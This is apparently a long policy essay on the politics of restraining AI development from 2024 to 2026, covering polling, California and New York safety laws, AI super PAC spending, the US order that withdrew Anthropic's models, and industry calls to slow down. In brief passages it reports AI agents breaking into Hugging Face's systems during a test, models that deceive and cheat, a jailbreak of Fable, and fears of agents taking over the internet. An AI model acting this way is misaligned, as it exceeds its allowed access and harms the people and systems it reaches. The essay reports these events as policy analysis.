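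Support for stopping depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, whereas those in the Future of Life Institute's poll could support both a pause and regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and those two goals conflict unless China slows down as well.

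Answers about the danger also vary with the question's wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including the 38% of all adults who were "very" concerned. But when YouGov (2026) asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, only 22% agreed. These results are compatible, since a person can sensibly worry about a danger without thinking it certain. They suggest that most Americans see a risk worth guarding against, and that a minority see one that would justify stopping almost whatever the consequences.

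### How much AI matters to voters

Voters who choose a candidate because of AI give up the chance to choose for another reason, a trade-off they don't face when agreeing with a pollster. Before the November 2026 elections, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote, and AI came eleventh (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). It was very important to 44% of them, compared with 84% for the economy and 68% for healthcare, and it mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than to supporters of Republican ones (34%). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and NORC also found the economy and living costs far ahead of AI.

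Campaigners can cite more impressive numbers, such as a survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". But this wording gives voters a reason to agree and leaves out the other 15 issues on which they might disagree with that candidate.

Many people also doubt that their wishes will count. Bryson Gillette found that 75% of adults expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, and about half expected it to arrive with minimal safeguards. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks taking his job, but "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The public widely recognizes the danger but is not very ready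 to act on it, and it was even less ready in 2024, when California's legislators took up the matter.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had then crossed. Versions that other developers made by modifying a covered model could also fall under the bill if the modification cost more than $10 million. Wiener said companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state.

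Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered crimes of similar gravity committed by a model with little human oversight.

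The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026, a report to the state attorney general within 72 hours of any safety incident, and protection for employees who raised concerns. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

SB 1047 would have let developers keep training ever larger models, and they would have controlled the off switch it required. But it would also have turned LeCun's assurance about an off switch into a legal duty and let a public official ask a court to act against a company before a disaster. LeCun opposed the bill. He thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

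### The arguments and the lobbying

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Opposition then grew, and Wiener made large concessions in August. He dropped a proposed new agency and criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving a "reasonable assurance" of safety. The state assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the senate approved the changes by 30 to 9.

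Three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, formally sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Supporters argued that it would require little more of the largest developers than the voluntary commitments they had already made to governments. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

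OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with the venture capital firm a16z, the startup investor Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate dangers to national security and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed.

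The most serious objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only models that the developer still controlled, but a company could have been liable if it failed to take reasonable care to stop others from turning its model into a weapon. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this would discourage companies from sharing models that universities and small firms depend on. She was right that the bill would have made open release riskier for the largest companies. Its supporters could answer that companies should bear that risk when they release a model able to help kill thousands of people, especially because they cannot take it back.

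Critics also pointed out that in 2024 nobody had a reliable way to measure whether a model could enable a catastrophe. A legal duty to prevent "unreasonable" risk is hard to meet or enforce when experts cannot agree how large the risk is. This was a good argument for flexible rules, but it was no reason to think the companies' own judgements were more reliable.

### Two polls about the same bill

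Both sides claimed that Californians agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told respondents that SB 1047 would require developers to test advanced AI for safety, and would make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support in its polls rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. The Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. It told respondents that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them.

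The Chamber's question was more misleading than the institute's. The final bill created no agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and few small startups can spend $100 million on training a model. But the institute mentioned no costs in its question, and people with no settled opinion of a bill will often approve of "safety tests". We can't learn much from either result about what Californians would have wanted after hearing a fair debate.

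Two years later, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters nationwide and presented most proposals alongside the strongest objection to each, which made it harder for respondents to agree with everything. The proposal for the federal government to override state AI laws did worst. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, so the survey is weaker evidence than those by Pew or NORC.

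### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models based only on their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted any rules to be based on better evidence about what AI systems could do, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

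His point about size soon looked stronger. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with capable models. By the company's own account, the final training run for one of them cost less than $6 million, so a $100 million threshold would have missed it. Still, size was the best rough guide available to which models would first have dangerous new abilities, and the bill let a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027. Legislators can widen a law that covers too few models, but the veto left all of them uncovered.

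We can't tell how far lobbying influenced Newsom. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, so he was not against regulating the industry. His stated reasons resembled those of AI companies, but also those of academics who held no shares in them. An override would have needed two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the senate but was six short in the assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor for more than four decades. So one official's decision was final, even though both chambers had passed the bill by wide margins.

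### The laws that followed

Newsom asked three experts, including Li, who had opposed the bill, to advise the state on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in June 2025, neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they handle risks and report incidents after release, outsiders check the companies' claims, and the law protects whistleblowers.

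The report was closer to Wiener's position than to the veto on two points. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that good evidence includes predictions as well as harms already observed. They also called thresholds such as computing cost imperfect but often necessary, provided that officials keep them up to date. However, they did not recommend letting the state forbid a model's release.

Wiener turned much of this advice into SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed a year after the veto. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes had meanwhile passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after they agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

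| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
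| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws require companies to follow their safety plans as well as publish them. A company that promises to halt a model at some level of danger and then releases it anyway breaks the law. But the company writes the promise itself and can revise it later. A fine of $1 million is also less than a day's revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties, which all take in more than $500 million a year.

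### Attempts to override the states

The industry's allies in Washington had tried to block such laws before either governor signed one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision, after governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. An attempt to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

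President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws remained. In November 2026, a main dispute between the AI industry's political committees was still whether Congress should replace those laws with a single national system, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

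Companies have a reasonable case for uniform rules, since following fifty different safety regimes would be expensive and would not make people proportionally safer. But the ten-year ban offered no national rules in exchange. If it had passed, it would have blocked state rules for a decade, and Congress would have been under no obligation to replace them.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, investors and executives who wanted light national rules for AI set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to influence who would regulate the technology. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network copied a group that had spent tens of millions of dollars for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future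 raised $125 million in its first half-year, by its own count. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, and the investors Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, who had written in 2023 that people control AI.

Public First, which supports stricter regulation, also had rich donors, including Anthropic and Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that it spent more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. So the contest was partly between two groups of builders.

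The largest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Sledge (2026) tracked this spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. About 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in the primaries went to this race, according to Sledge's figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores said that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other legislators may also have concluded from it that a safety bill could hurt them politically, although Bores might have lost without the spending.

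The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later cut his ties. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The network did poorly where its money might have mattered. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She received more than $4.1 million of support from the network, according to NDTV Profit, but lost in a strongly Republican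 state.

Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping the party in key races. In local votes, 43 cities restricted the building of data centres.

In NBC's exit poll on election day, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That figure is not directly comparable with Pew's ranking, in which AI came eleventh. A voter can call many things a major factor, and the exit poll question combined AI with data centres, which people also oppose because of electricity prices, noise and water. Pew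 found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked such politicians.

Opposition to data centres shows that people can obstruct AI development when it affects their own neighbourhood. A town council can refuse a permit without persuading a governor or 60 senators. The refusal does restrain development, but only at one site, because a company can usually build elsewhere. The opposition is also mainly about local costs, so it would weaken if companies paid residents' electricity bills, even if the AI there became more dangerous.

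The elections gave legislators some reason to fear voters more than AI money. They were a poor test of whether the public wants to halt AI development, since neither network called for a halt. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Candidates can evidently go against the donors who back them, and they can also go against voters.

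Nine days after the elections, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division, Google and Meta from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

### Defeat by concentrated interests, or slow progress

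The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost five companies $100 million each and benefit 39 million Californians by $20 each. The total benefit of $780 million would exceed the total cost of $500 million. But each company has reason to spend millions on lobbying against the law, while few residents would give up an afternoon to support it for $20.

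Olson's theory describes parts of the story well. Companies and investors opposed a popular bill, and one governor vetoed it. The weaker laws that followed left out the provisions that builders had fought hardest, including the ban on dangerous releases. Legislators also need builders' knowledge, which gives builders an advantage that Olson's theory does not depend on. In a debate presented by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argued that governments are so far behind on AI that they often do not know what to ask. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, replied that companies should supply information but not write the rules that bind them. Both can be right, in which case the public depends on builders for the facts it needs to restrain them.

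Olson's theory fits the legislature less well, because SB 1047 passed both chambers by large majorities even though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The theory also assumes that each person has little at stake, but someone who believed that AI might kill their children would have far more than $20 at stake. Californians did not flood Newsom's office with protests, which suggests that most of them did not believe this or had not heard of the bill. Their weakness in 2024 therefore came at least partly from shallow awareness of the issue, not just from poor organisation.

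On the more hopeful reading, government was working at its usual pace. Fifteen months after the veto, two of the states that matter most to the industry had AI safety laws. Their disclosure requirements may lead to stronger rules by giving officials and voters facts that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Regulation of steamboats and mines developed in similar stages, and the near-unanimous vote against the ten-year ban suggests that the industry cannot easily take the power to regulate AI away from the states.

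This seems right about regulation in general, and it should make anyone hesitate to say that the companies simply get their way. But the public-authority premise is about the power to stop AI development, and there is much less evidence of that power. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official halt a training run or forbids a release that a company's own plan allows. Almost three years will have passed between Wiener's first bill and the date New York's law takes effect. That would be quick for most industries, but it is slow for one that releases several generations of its product in that time.

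The rules that make laws hard to pass favour whoever wants to continue developing AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said in a statement carried by NDTV Profit that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same rule protects state laws from being overridden by an ordinary bill, but companies keep building while Congress neither regulates AI nor overrides the states. In the new Congress that meets in January 2027, a law to halt frontier development would need those 60 votes and the signature of Trump, who opposes slowing down. If he vetoed it, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him.

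## The US order that withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US government took two of the world's most capable models offline without needing a new law. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that day, and within hours the company had switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer.

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

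In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI security because he did not want to slow innovation, but signed one on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. The order stated that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

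On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The letter arrived three days later. Its main sentence required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model to any "foreign person" anywhere (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone.

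### Two accounts of the danger

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain how. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the worry to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found one. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

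The administration described a more serious problem and an uncooperative company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's handling of the vulnerability.

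Outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they disagree about the motive for the order. Revenge is one possible motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But revenge does not explain everything that followed, because Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and the administration soon asked OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, to hold back a model too.

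### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic restored Fable the next day with an extra safeguard, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these two models and future ones. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

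Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". Twelve days later the administration approved a broad launch.

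Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the executive order says. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight would find it hard to treat a request from the same officials as optional. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, came close to confirming this before a House committee in July. He said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the order (S&P Global, 2026).

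### How export law reached an AI model

Export controls govern what Americans may send abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, they cover technology as well as goods. They can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually publishes its export rules. When it wants to act faster, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

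It is doubtful that using a model online counts as exporting it. The case for export controls is clearest for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed for cyberattacks. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

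Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of technology. The bureau has said that the mere possibility of access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of the original's answers, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished computer programs, even though a patient engineer can work out a program's source code from the program itself. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

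Anthropic had few ways to object to the order, and it obeyed and negotiated. The statute (text on govinfo) exempts export controls from the federal rules on public notice and comment and on judicial review of agency decisions. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter also does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions involve. A company called Legion Legaltech still sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond export law. But anyone who defied the order while a court considered it would have risked the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" threatened in the letter.

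### How much the order stopped

The events of June show that the US government can stop American companies from releasing AI models, though people who despair of restraining AI sometimes say that nobody can. With one letter, the government forced the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI then limited its next model on request. Officials could probably have blocked much more, since Anthropic's own criticism was that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

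The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not restrict development. Anthropic could still run Mythos for its American staff, train a successor, and use Mythos to help build it. The order could hinder that work only by shutting out foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. If Commerce kept every new American model off the market for a year, companies would still have the models, but they would lose revenue and might buy fewer chips, which would slow their work.

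Withdrawing a model makes sense when the danger is that hackers will misuse it. It works much less well against misaligned AI, which could do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The US government's power to have models withdrawn also does not extend outside the US. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes as the first Chinese model to beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can withdraw the model by writing to its developer.

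### The framework that the public may not read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the start of August and decided to keep it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the executive order did not require publication. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the contents, citing people briefed on White House meetings. The framework leaves out open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, a company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access goes further than export law because it restricts use inside the company, but it would last at most 30 days and apply only if the company takes part.

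In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. In June, officials also told the government's AI testing unit to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

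Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four agencies. It reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the refusal came on 30 October and covered all 30 records officials had found, 60 pages in total. The framework itself is seven pages long. Nvidia staff took part in the White House meetings on it, so at least one company with a large stake in AI probably knows more about the rules than the public does.

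### Whether society made the decision

The American public did not vote on withdrawing Fable, but governments rarely hold a vote before they act. Voters elected Trump, Trump appointed Lutnick, and Congress gave the Commerce Department its export powers in 2018. France controls its borders through a similar chain of authority. An official who learns on a Friday that a public model can be turned into a cyber weapon can't wait for Congress to pass a law. Even Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

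Security is also a good reason for some of the secrecy. Publishing a hacking test would show attackers what to try and let companies prepare their models for the questions. This justifies hiding the details of the tests, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that it does not justify hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. The White House has not relied on security alone. A spokesperson said that officials would not necessarily broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified", TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported. In June secrecy may have delayed a remedy, because Lutnick's letter did not identify the flaw Anthropic had to fix.

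Elections give people control over officials only if voters can find out what the officials did and why. The government published no standard for judging Fable too dangerous on 12 June or safe enough on 1 July, so voters lack facts they need to judge whether officials overreacted or gave in too early. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

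The officials acted because they feared that foreign military intelligence would use the models, not because they feared displacement. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he said the work on it had strengthened "America's leadership in AI". The president they serve opposes slowing AI development. The officials had the power to stop a release, but nothing they said suggests they would use that power to protect people's control over their own future.

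Congress could make this power more accountable to the public. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an agency that would have to prove its case, obtain independent confirmation of the danger and explain each restriction in writing. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. Voters could then judge officials on a published record of their decisions, including decisions to allow releases.

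Only Americans would have a say in such a law. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Foreign customers had just lost Fable because of a decision their governments had no part in. They would also have had no say if the US government had decided to leave a dangerous model running.

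## The AI companies' request to be slowed down, July to December 2026

Less than seven weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, more than a thousand people at AI companies asked the US government to help slow AI development. Several chief executives made similar requests in September and November. Some of the people asking for restraint were in charge of training the models, which suggests that seeing a danger is not enough to make builders stop.

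### The staff letter of 28 July

AI companies had begun to discuss a slowdown in public by early June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He also said the industry might have to pace itself while society adapted.

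The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The letter asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It asked only for these means, so the government could grant the request in full without any company having to slow down.

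A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on the day the letter came out. The list had 1,134 names or anonymous entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatories as 1,324. They included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer.

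The signatories who added comments wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google asked only that companies be "intentional" about how they introduce AI to the world. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. That aim is sensible if Fudenberg and Koh are right that firms may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do.

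### A resignation and a plan

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The novelist Robin Sloan quoted the passage in *Pacing consensus* (2026).

Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He rejected the excuse that competitors would go ahead anyway, and suggested that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The July letter,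 which he had also signed, had asked for far less. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

On 12 September Amodei (2026) published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

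Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive and cheat, so there is now something to study. If slowing down won an extra year or two, he wrote, people could use it to reduce the risk greatly. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting, and proposed three steps:

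1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

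Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump refused to slow down, in large part because of China.

### Whether two companies could simply stop

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, answered Amodei and Altman the next day. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and the ability of their models. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he said, they should slow down, and they needed nobody's permission to do so. He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to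 "agree not to build it".

Sacks gives the same reply that LeCun gave in 2023, but specifies who "you" refers to. This avoids the equivocation, because he names two companies that can make decisions and predicts that they could do what they say is necessary. The companies answer that none of them can slow the field alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a choice between falling behind and losing control, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

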